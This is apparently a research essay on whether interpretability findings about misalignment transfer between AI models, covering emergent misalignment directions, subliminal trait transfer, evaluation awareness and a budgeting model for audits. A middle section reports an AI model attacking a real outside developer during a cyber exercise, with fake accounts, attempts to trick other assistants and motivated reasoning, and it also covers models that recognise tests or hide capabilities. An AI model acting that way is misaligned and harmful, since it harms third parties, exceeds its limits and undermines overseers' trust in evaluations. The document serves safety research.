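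A simple way to find such a direction is to average a model's activations over malicious answers and subtract the average over acceptable ones. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 with several fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family and concluded that the models converge on a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one fine-tuned model also reduced misalignment in others.

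The similarity extends to some of the components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five every time. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads common to all three would be

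$$368 \times \left(\frac{5}{368}\right)^3 \approx 0.001$$

The draws were not really random, because all three versions started from the same weights and some heads may be influential after any fine-tuning. But the heads did affect behaviour. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the three shared heads' outputs between versions, the substitutes had 59% to 119% of the original effect on which answers the model preferred. Those tests used only nine prompts.

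OpenAI found shared features in a much larger model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and amplified each one to see whether it made the original model malicious. The strongest effect came from a "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. This feature was active in every misaligned version they tested, and its activity perfectly distinguished those versions from the well-behaved ones.

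The feature could also give an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the behavioural test showed no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They also point out that this was an easy audit because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it readily, and had a copy of the model from just before it appeared.

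Emergent misalignment involves more than one feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) looked at the features that had become less active in misaligned versions. The feature whose activity fell most seems to represent the normal assistant character, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned versions.

A different search method led to a different main feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad answers from the same model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. The top feature in a broadly misaligned model was one for provocative, extreme language, and it was also the top feature in a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Two apparently different faults can therefore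 share a feature, which is encouraging for transfer, but researchers who each relied on a different search method could disagree about which feature matters most.

### Where the common direction breaks down

Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment has one common direction, even among models fine-tuned from the same base. They varied both the subject and the format of the bad examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code with the same content.

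| Fine-tuning data compared | Base model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | OLMo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

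The directions are similar when the examples are ordinary conversations, but have much less in common, or nothing, when one set is in code.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, since the toxic persona feature was active in models trained on insecure code as well. But two directions can share a feature and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose that each consists of the same shared part, of length 1, and a separate part of length 3, with all of these parts at right angles. The cosine similarity is then

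$$\frac{1}{1^2 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

although both directions contain the shared part in full. An average difference between answers includes style, subject and format along with malice, and an SAE may be able to separate them. OpenAI also found that the model trained on code had the most unusual combination of active features.

Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with a common direction. The version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. An auditor who tried to fix the model by removing that second direction would have made it worse. This may be because the intervention also removed something protective, like the assistant feature in GPT-4o.

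Li and colleagues did find a pattern that held in Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the base model's activations on each test prompt were to its activations on the bad examples. After fine-tuning, the models were more malicious on the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Grouping the prompts and choosing the best layer probably made the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts. Still, this is the result we would expect if weak universality holds.

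The most direct evidence on transfer between model families is a negative result. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. The models then often put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction prevented this in 21 to 51 of 115 answers. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on the specific direction.

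Syed then used linear maps to carry each direction into the other three models. In six of the twelve pairings, subtracting the mapped direction reduced the number of answers containing the unwanted code by 13 to 46. But random directions, or ones at right angles to the mapped direction, worked about as well, so any sufficiently large disturbance might have had the same effect. Syed notes that Jiralerspong and Bricken did not run such controls when they transferred sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, so their result is less certain.

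The families could still share a direction despite this result. Syed recorded activations on only 115 prompts, far less data than Kim and colleagues used to attach a model, so the maps may have been poor. Unrequested code is also a narrow measure of misalignment, and a model could stop producing it without becoming less malicious. A better test would fit the maps on far more text, measure harmful intentions in the answers, and keep Syed's controls.

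### Traits that pass between related models

Subliminal learning gives different evidence about how far traits are specific to a model. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls and trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, but mainly when it had the same base model as the teacher.

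Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a direction in the activations. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, which affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers most easily by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference for owls.

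The direction for the same preference affects numbers differently in another model. Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own directions for ten traits and had it predict numbers written by Qwen with the same traits. The steering made OLMo's predictions worse, so learning its own version of the trait gives a student from another family little or no help in predicting the numbers.

The rule that teacher and student must share a base model is too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable control model did.

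| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Separately trained models can therefore influence each other through numbers, but usually much less than models that share a base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats, a student with the same base named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters by training on general answers from a more skilled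 Qwen teacher, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

Traits pass between model families more easily when the training material carries meaning. Training on ordinary sentences has passed preferences between families, even after filtering. Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and when the team left these out in one pairing of different-sized Pythia models, the preference barely transferred.

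This does not count strongly against universality. Suppose the teacher and student have exactly the same features, but with directions that differ by a rotation. Training the student on numbers shaped by the teacher's directions would still transfer little, because ordinary training does not correct for the rotation. An auditor who can fit a map between the two models has the information needed to correct for it.

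It does show that auditors cannot rely on filtering text to keep a bad trait from spreading within a lineage. A developer that trains a new version on an older version's answers could pass on the trait even if every answer looks harmless. If auditors find such a trait in a reference model, they should look for it in models from the same base that learned from its outputs. Szablewski and colleagues accounted for this risk in their distilled models by always giving the student a different base from the teacher, so that it would learn the behaviour from what the teacher wrote about cakes, food and submarines.

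## Whether capability or observed misbehaviour is the better guide

Findings about misbehaviour carry over fairly well within some lineages but much less reliably between model families, so some models will need to be studied separately. Researchers could choose them by capability or by how badly they behave in tests. Capability is the better guide if large models contain dangerous mechanisms that small ones lack, while misbehaviour is better if researchers can identify the dangerous models from tests before examining their internals.

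### Recognising tests

Researchers can study a mechanism in small models and extrapolate if it grows steadily with model size, but they have to study the largest models if it appears suddenly.

The ability to recognise tests seems to grow steadily. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to read from a model's activations whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The probes found a stronger signal in larger models of the Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families, and size seemed to matter more than family. The trend followed a power law, in which the signal $S$ depends on the number of parameters $N$:

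$$S = cN^k$$

Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the signal by the same factor, $10^k$. With an invented $k$ of 0.05, that factor is 1.12. If a probe scored 0.60 on a model with 1 billion parameters, it should score about 0.67 at 10 billion and 0.75 at 100 billion. The trend can't continue forever, because a probe's score can't exceed 1.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. It built a probe for every layer from 203 pairs of prompts and tested the probes on a separate benchmark. It found that the depth at which models represent the signal changes with their size, so researchers could miss it by looking only in the layer where a small model has it, as with previous-token heads. Neither study shows whether the models use the signal.

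### Reporting on internal states

Some models can notice when researchers tamper with their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The model sometimes detects one and names the concept, although the rest of its answer may be invented. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

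A much less capable open model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, seemed to lack this ability. It reported only 0.3% of injections in a related test in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). But the logit lens showed clear signs of detection inside the network that faded in the final layers. When the team gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

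The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the team had injected. The information in its answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine concepts were equally common, the maximum would be $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so the model went from 19% of the maximum to 33%.

Qwen, the weaker model, could already detect injections but rarely reported them. Comparing only the default answers, 20% for Opus and 0.3% for Qwen, could therefore wrongly suggest that introspection appears suddenly in the most capable models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites other work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%. Models much smaller than 32 billion parameters may lack the mechanism altogether.

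### Harmful behaviour in successive models

The evidence on deception is less direct, because it comes mostly from successive commercial models, which differ in training as well as size. The best recent comparison followed an incident in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and it attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the developer's project, created several fake accounts to press for approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine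 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises of this kind. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another way in. The team counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its written reasoning to find out why it stopped when it did not try.

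| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
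| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. That looks like the sudden appearance of something new, but steady improvement can produce the same pattern. An attack of this kind requires many steps, such as opening an account and writing code that works. If it takes ten steps and a model manages each with probability $p$, it completes the attack with probability

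$$p^{10}$$

which is 3% for $p = 0.7$, 11% for $p = 0.8$ and 35% for $p = 0.9$. A model's willingness to attack could stay the same while its success rate rose more than tenfold.

GPT-5.5's stated reasons support this explanation, since it mostly gave up because of obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think obstacles may partly explain why attack rates rose with capability, both among OpenAI's models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If so, the weaker model is already willing to attack, and researchers could study that willingness there.

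Other changes are harder to explain by steady improvement. GPT-5.5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. peralice found a similarly abrupt change between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in how the models responded to a line saying they were in a benchmark. New training methods could have caused both changes without any new ability.

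The internal signals measured so far seem to grow gradually, while their effect on a model's behaviour can change abruptly from one release to the next. Small models are therefore a reasonable place to look for the signals, but researchers have to study a new model directly to learn how the signals affect its behaviour.

### Picking out the models that misbehave

AISI identified one misalignment-prone model by comparing behaviour, without examining any model's internals. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of 500 runs, nearly twice the rate of the next model, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

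The team also replayed the original incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

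In its reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the developer was simulated, often on bad grounds. For example, it took a project file with instructions for Claude as a sign that an AI was running the project, though many human programmers use such files. The clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning".

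This makes Mythos 5 a promising model for interpretability research. The team had only the model's own written reasoning and answers as evidence. Researchers with access to its activations could check whether it represented the developer as real while writing that the developer was simulated. If it did, a monitor that reads activations might detect the attack when one that reads the reasoning would not.

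The bottom of the ranking is less informative. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 exercises, but it frequently continued the attack in the replay, which began after the model had overcome most of the obstacles. The exercises alone would have put it among the safest of the eight models. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% could also be too low.

Even a true zero leaves some doubt. If a model attacks in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no attack in 300 independent runs is

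$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so Opus 5.5's record is just compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. The real uncertainty is greater because the 300 runs repeated the same 100 scenarios three times each.

Rankings can also change with the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 looked nearly harmless in AISI's exercises. But when Anthropic replayed a different incident involving Mythos 5, it found that both models acted harmfully at "concerning rates", though much less often than Mythos 5.

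### Why the newer Claude models attacked less

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

One explanation for the newer models' improvement is that Anthropic's training got better, so they would behave better in real work too. The other is that they are about as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but hold back when they recognise a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

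The newer models usually wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which fits the first explanation. But a model trying to pass a test could write the same thing.

The rates for the newer Claude models could be too low, but GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. The model usually stated that its results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. Even so, its attacks broke the rules of the exercise. A model that attacks only when it believes its surroundings are fake is still dangerous, because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

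### What internal evidence could settle

A simple calculation shows what researchers need to measure. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $r_1$ its attack rate in those runs and $r_0$ its attack rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1 - a)\,r_0$$

Suppose that Opus 5 is as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise a test, so $r_0$ is 60%, and that it never attacks when it recognises one, so $r_1$ is zero. Its overall attack rate would then be 1% only if it recognised the test in about 98% of runs. If it recognised the test in only 80%, its attack rate in the other runs could be at most 5%, and better training would probably be the main reason for its low overall rate.

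Written reasoning gives a poor estimate of $a$, because it misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, which natural language autoencoders can reveal. The comparison could still mislead if the runs in which the model never suspected a test were also those in which it never came close to attacking.

Researchers could learn more by subtracting the direction for recognising tests from the activations of a newer model such as Opus 5, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and repeating the 100 exercises. If Opus 5's attack rate rose from 1% to about 60%, recognition would explain nearly all of the difference from Mythos 5. If the rate stayed near 1%, training would explain nearly all of it. A rise to 20% would suggest that recognition accounted for about a third of the difference, or 19 of 59 percentage points.

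A rate that stayed near 1% would be evidence of better training only if the subtraction had worked. Researchers could check this by asking the model what the exercise was for. As with the Sonnet 4.5 result, they would also need better controls, such as subtracting unrelated directions. Research on introspection suggests another complication, which is that the model might notice the change to its activations and take it as a sign of a test.

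The reverse experiment, adding the direction to Mythos 5's activations, would also be useful. Mythos 5 could often identify the test when asked, but hardly ever considered the possibility while it worked. If adding the direction stopped the attacks, the newer models may differ from Mythos 5 mainly in how readily they consider that they might be in a test. Anthropic could run both experiments, but most outsiders lack the necessary access.

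### Why METR's review makes capability the signal

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

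This reasoning depends on the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. Suppose nobody knows whether a model attempts serious harm in 1 task out of 100 or 1 in a million. If only 1 attempt in 100,000 would succeed, the chance of success per task is at most 1 in 10 million, and the uncertainty about the model's aims hardly matters. If a more capable model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 10, the chance per task is at least 1 in 10 million, which was the maximum for the weaker model, and could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

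Researchers can tolerate not knowing a model's aims while the model is too weak to do much harm. Once it becomes capable of serious harm, they have to find out what those aims are. They can therefore use increases in capability to decide when to study a model more closely, but not to predict what they will find.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities also needs to state which models it covers, and any model outside that scope needs a new argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, but only within a specified scope.

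The study has to begin before the old argument fails. If a detailed study takes twelve weeks and a new model comes out every ten, researchers who want results on the day a dangerous model appears must start two weeks before its predecessor comes out. Unless the developer gives them early access, they will have to study a model two releases older than the dangerous one. This plan depends on their findings still holding after two updates, so the abrupt changes between recent versions are a serious problem for it.

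### Capability is hard to measure too

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR said it would need harder tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted earlier trends.

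The warning may also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Measured capability also depends on test conditions. AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed both how capable they appeared and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance. Even a change of prompt can reveal an ability that standard tests miss, as it did with the Qwen model's ability to detect injections.

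Finally, a misaligned model could deliberately do badly in capability tests. One limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. If a model hides what it can do, researchers who rank models by capability will underrate a model they should worry about. They would need to check for deception before trusting the ranking.

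### Where each guide works better

Observed misbehaviour is the better guide for choosing between models of similar capability, provided the misbehaviour is frequent and the models don't recognise that they are being tested. It is also better for explaining a particular fault. Mythos 5 attacked so often that 170 runs would yield about a hundred attacks to study, whereas getting as many from Mythos 5.1 would take about 30,000 runs.

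Capability is the better guide when observed rates of misbehaviour are all close to zero, when models recognise the tests, or when the main reason to think a model is safe is that it is too weak to do much harm. In these cases, a low rate is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do in real use.

Suppose a newer model would do three times as much harm as Mythos 5 in each attack. If the newer model really attacks in 1% of comparable situations, Mythos 5 is twenty times as dangerous. If it holds back only because it recognises the tests, and would otherwise attack as often as Mythos 5, it is three times as dangerous. Test behaviour cannot show which is true, so the newer model needs a closer look even though Mythos 5 has the worse record.

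Capability and observed misbehaviour lead to the same choice when one model is both among the most capable and unusually prone to misbehave. Mythos 5 was both when AISI tested it in July. By September, Mythos 5.1 was newer, but Mythos 5 still had the worse record, so the two criteria led to different choices. The most informative study would then compare the two models, because studying only one cannot show what changed between them.

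## How to divide a research budget among models

A rough calculation can show which factors matter when choosing between a very capable model and a badly behaved one. The inputs are illustrative guesses, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own and see whether the ranking changes.

The earlier coverage calculation gave every model equal weight. This one values a study by the harm it prevents on average:

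$$\text{value per unit of cost} = \frac{H \times u \times c}{K}$$

Here $H$ is the harm at stake if the model is misaligned, $u$ is the chance that it has an undetected misalignment, $c$ is the chance that a study catches it, and $K$ is the cost of the study. The formula assumes that somebody acts on what the study finds. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes this as a standard for the whole field, defining research as actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

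Suppose that a frontier model has 100 units of harm at stake, a 10% chance of undetected misalignment and a 20% chance that a study catches it, and that the study costs 10. Its value per unit of cost is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.10 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.20$$

A small model that often misbehaves has only 0.5 units of harm at stake. But the chance of undetected misalignment is 50%, a study has a 60% chance of catching it, and the study costs 2:

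$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{2} = 0.075$$

The small model's problems are more likely to exist and easier to find, but they matter so little that studying the frontier model is worth much more.

This leaves out what the small model could teach researchers about the frontier model. Let $t$ be the chance that studying the small model also catches a problem in the frontier model, given that a direct study would have caught it. A direct study prevents 100 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 2 units of harm on average, so the small study prevents an extra $2t$ at a cost of 2. That adds

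$$\frac{t \times 2}{2} = t$$

to its value per unit of cost, for a total of $0.075 + t$. The small model should come first if $t$ exceeds 0.125.

With these numbers, small models are the better choice if even a modest share of the findings transfers to frontier models, and the frontier model is better if none does. The threshold is low because researchers can study five small models for the price of one frontier model. If each of those five studies catches an eighth of what a frontier study would have caught, together they prevent as much harm as the frontier study. This holds only if they inform different frontier models or reveal different problems, because finding the same problem again in the same model prevents no further harm.

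### Which inputs change the order

If nothing transfers, the frontier model still ranks first unless one of the inputs is badly wrong. The small model would overtake it if the frontier model's harm at stake were below 37.5, its chance of undetected misalignment were below 3.75%, the chance of catching a problem were below 7.5%, or the study cost more than about 27. The small model would also rank first if its own harm at stake were above 1.3 or its study cost less than 0.75. Raising the small model's chance of misalignment to 100% would not be enough to put it first.

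With transfer, the threshold is the ratio of the two costs minus the ratio of the harm that each study prevents directly:

$$\frac{2}{10} - \frac{0.15}{2} = 0.125$$

| Change to one input | Transfer needed for the small model to come first |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.125 |
| Twice as much harm at stake in the frontier model | 0.163 |
| Half as much harm at stake in the frontier model | 0.050 |
| The frontier study costs twice as much | 0.025 |
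| The frontier study costs half as much | 0.325 |
| Twice as much harm at stake in the small model | 0.050 |
| The small study costs twice as much | 0.325 |

The costs of studying the models affect the choice more than the stakes do. The threshold never rises above 0.2, however much harm the frontier model could do, because higher stakes also make what we learn about the frontier model from the small one more valuable. So two people can agree that frontier models are by far the most dangerous and still disagree about which models to study.

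### How well anyone knows the inputs

Developers describe the chance of undetected misalignment in words, without giving a number. For example, in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If the chance of undetected misalignment were 1% instead of 10%, the frontier model's value would fall from 0.20 to 0.02, and the small model would rank first even without transfer.

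*AuditBench* gives some idea of how often a study catches a problem. Sheshadri and colleagues' success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had milder training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it by nearly four percentage points in the hardest. So 0.6 for the small model is optimistic, though better tools could make it realistic. The method in *Introspection Adapters* (2026) for getting models to report behaviours they have learned beat every earlier tool on the same benchmark.

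The cost ratio of five to one may be too low. Barez and colleagues point out that training a cross-layer transcoder, a tool for finding features, can take thousands of GPU-hours even for a model with 9 billion parameters. If a frontier study cost 100 units, its value per unit would be only 0.02.

Nobody has measured $t$. It is probably higher between a frontier model and a smaller model from the same developer than between unrelated models, and probably low if the smaller model is a model organism. Szablewski and colleagues concluded that their results cast substantial doubt on current organisms as stand-ins for real misbehaviour. Misalignment directions have transferred poorly between model families, so a sensible guess of $t$ for an unrelated pair could be above or below 0.125.

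### A procedure for choosing

The best way to divide a budget depends on how well findings transfer between models, so researchers should measure transfer before they commit most of the budget. They can start by grouping the models into lineages and planning one full study per lineage, with a quick check of every version that people use. They can also note which models were trained on another model's answers, because these may have inherited its faults.

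The next step is a cheap test of transfer on a behaviour that researchers already understand. Suppose a small model and a frontier model both sometimes cheat on programming tests. Researchers find the direction behind the cheating in the small model, confirm that the two models are compatible, and transfer the direction to the frontier model. They then subtract it from the frontier model's activations, count how often the model still cheats, and compare this with the effect of subtracting random directions of the same size. If the transferred direction works no better than the random ones, nothing useful has transferred, even if the model cheats less often.

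Known behaviours usually transfer better than unknown ones, so a good result on one test is not an estimate of $t$. For example, refusal features transferred in Wu and Che's atlas, but Syed's misalignment directions did no better than random ones. Researchers should test several behaviours, including one as close as possible to the problem they fear, because a failure on that one would matter more than a success with refusal.

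After the tests, detailed work should focus on what did not transfer, including features that only one model seems to have and behaviours that tools from other models failed to explain. Researchers should also report how much of the model they examined. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that looks for a deception circuit and finds none after examining only 30% of the model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend a narrower claim, such as that no deception circuit turned up among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which also helps the next team decide where to look.

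Finally, researchers should set aside part of the budget for the models whose misalignment would do the most harm, even if the transfer tests went well.

### The split under different amounts of transfer

A larger example shows why this reserve is worth having. Suppose a government institute has 60 units to spend and can study ten frontier models, each from a different lineage. Each frontier model has a small counterpart that could reveal some of its problems. There are also many other small models that could not reveal any of these problems. The harm at stake, the chances and the costs are the same as before. The table shows how much harm each plan prevents.

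| Plan | No transfer ($t = 0$) | Partial transfer ($t = 0.3$) | Strong transfer ($t = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 frontier models | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 frontier and 5 small models | 10.8 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 frontier and 10 small models | 9.5 | 13.1 | 19.1 |
| 30 small models | 4.5 | 10.5 | 20.5 |

In the second plan, the five frontier studies prevent 10 units of harm and the five small ones prevent 0.75 directly. The small models are counterparts of the five frontier models that the institute did not study, so studying them also prevents $5 \times 2t$ units of harm in those frontier models. With partial transfer, this adds 3 units, for a total of 13.75.

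The best plan is to study only frontier models if nothing transfers and only small ones if transfer is strong. But an institute that studied only small models and was wrong about transfer would prevent 4.5 units of harm instead of 12. Studying five of each gets about 90% of the best result at both extremes and is the best of the four plans in between. This plan spends only a sixth of the budget on small models, so even a small amount of money for them is a good hedge.

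If the institute thinks that no transfer and strong transfer are equally likely, its best choice is the plan with five of each, which prevents 14.75 units of harm on average. If it could first find out which is true by testing for transfer, it would choose the better extreme plan and prevent an average of 16.25, a gain of 1.5. Testing all ten lineages at 0.5 each would use 5 units of the budget, which would otherwise have prevented at most 1 unit of harm. Reliable tests are therefore worth running, but the net gain may be only 0.5 units, and a misleading test could cancel it.

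### Developers, academics and governments

A developer usually has one newest model and full access to it, so its question is how many times to study that model. Suppose that each study uses a different method and has a 20% chance of catching a problem that the earlier ones missed. The value per unit of cost then falls by a fifth each time:

$$0.20,\quad 0.16,\quad 0.128,\quad 0.102,\quad 0.082,\quad 0.066$$

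If findings don't transfer between models, a developer with 60 units should study its newest model five times, after which the small model's 0.075 becomes the better use of money. The remaining 10 units would cover five small models. This calculation probably overstates the value of repeating studies, because similar methods tend to miss the same problems. If findings transfer, the developer should start with a smaller model of its own, which it can study before the large one finishes training.

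An academic group can rarely study a frontier model. If it has a budget of 10 units and studies five small models, it prevents $0.75 + 10t$ units of harm, which is 0.75 without transfer, 3.75 with partial transfer and 8.75 with strong transfer. So academics have the most to gain from learning whether findings transfer, but they can test this only on open models and have to hope that closed ones are similar.

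A government institute can compare models from several companies, which no developer can do with its competitors' models. But the companies may let the institute send prompts without letting it read activations. In that case, studying the companies' models directly is likely to reveal less, and small open models become more attractive to study.

| Group | No transfer | Partial transfer | Strong transfer |
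|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything on its newest model | A smaller model of its own first, then the newest | Mostly smaller models during development, and a direct study before release |
| Academic group | Open models that many people use | Small open models and tests of transfer | Small models chosen to match frontier ones |
| Government institute | Frontier models from several companies | About five-sixths on frontier models | Mostly small models, with a reserve for frontier ones |

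### The objection that studies catch too little

All of this assumes that studying a model's internals has a reasonable chance of finding something. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has doubted this for years. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out nearly all of that detail, including the unusual cases in which the model is most likely to be dangerous.

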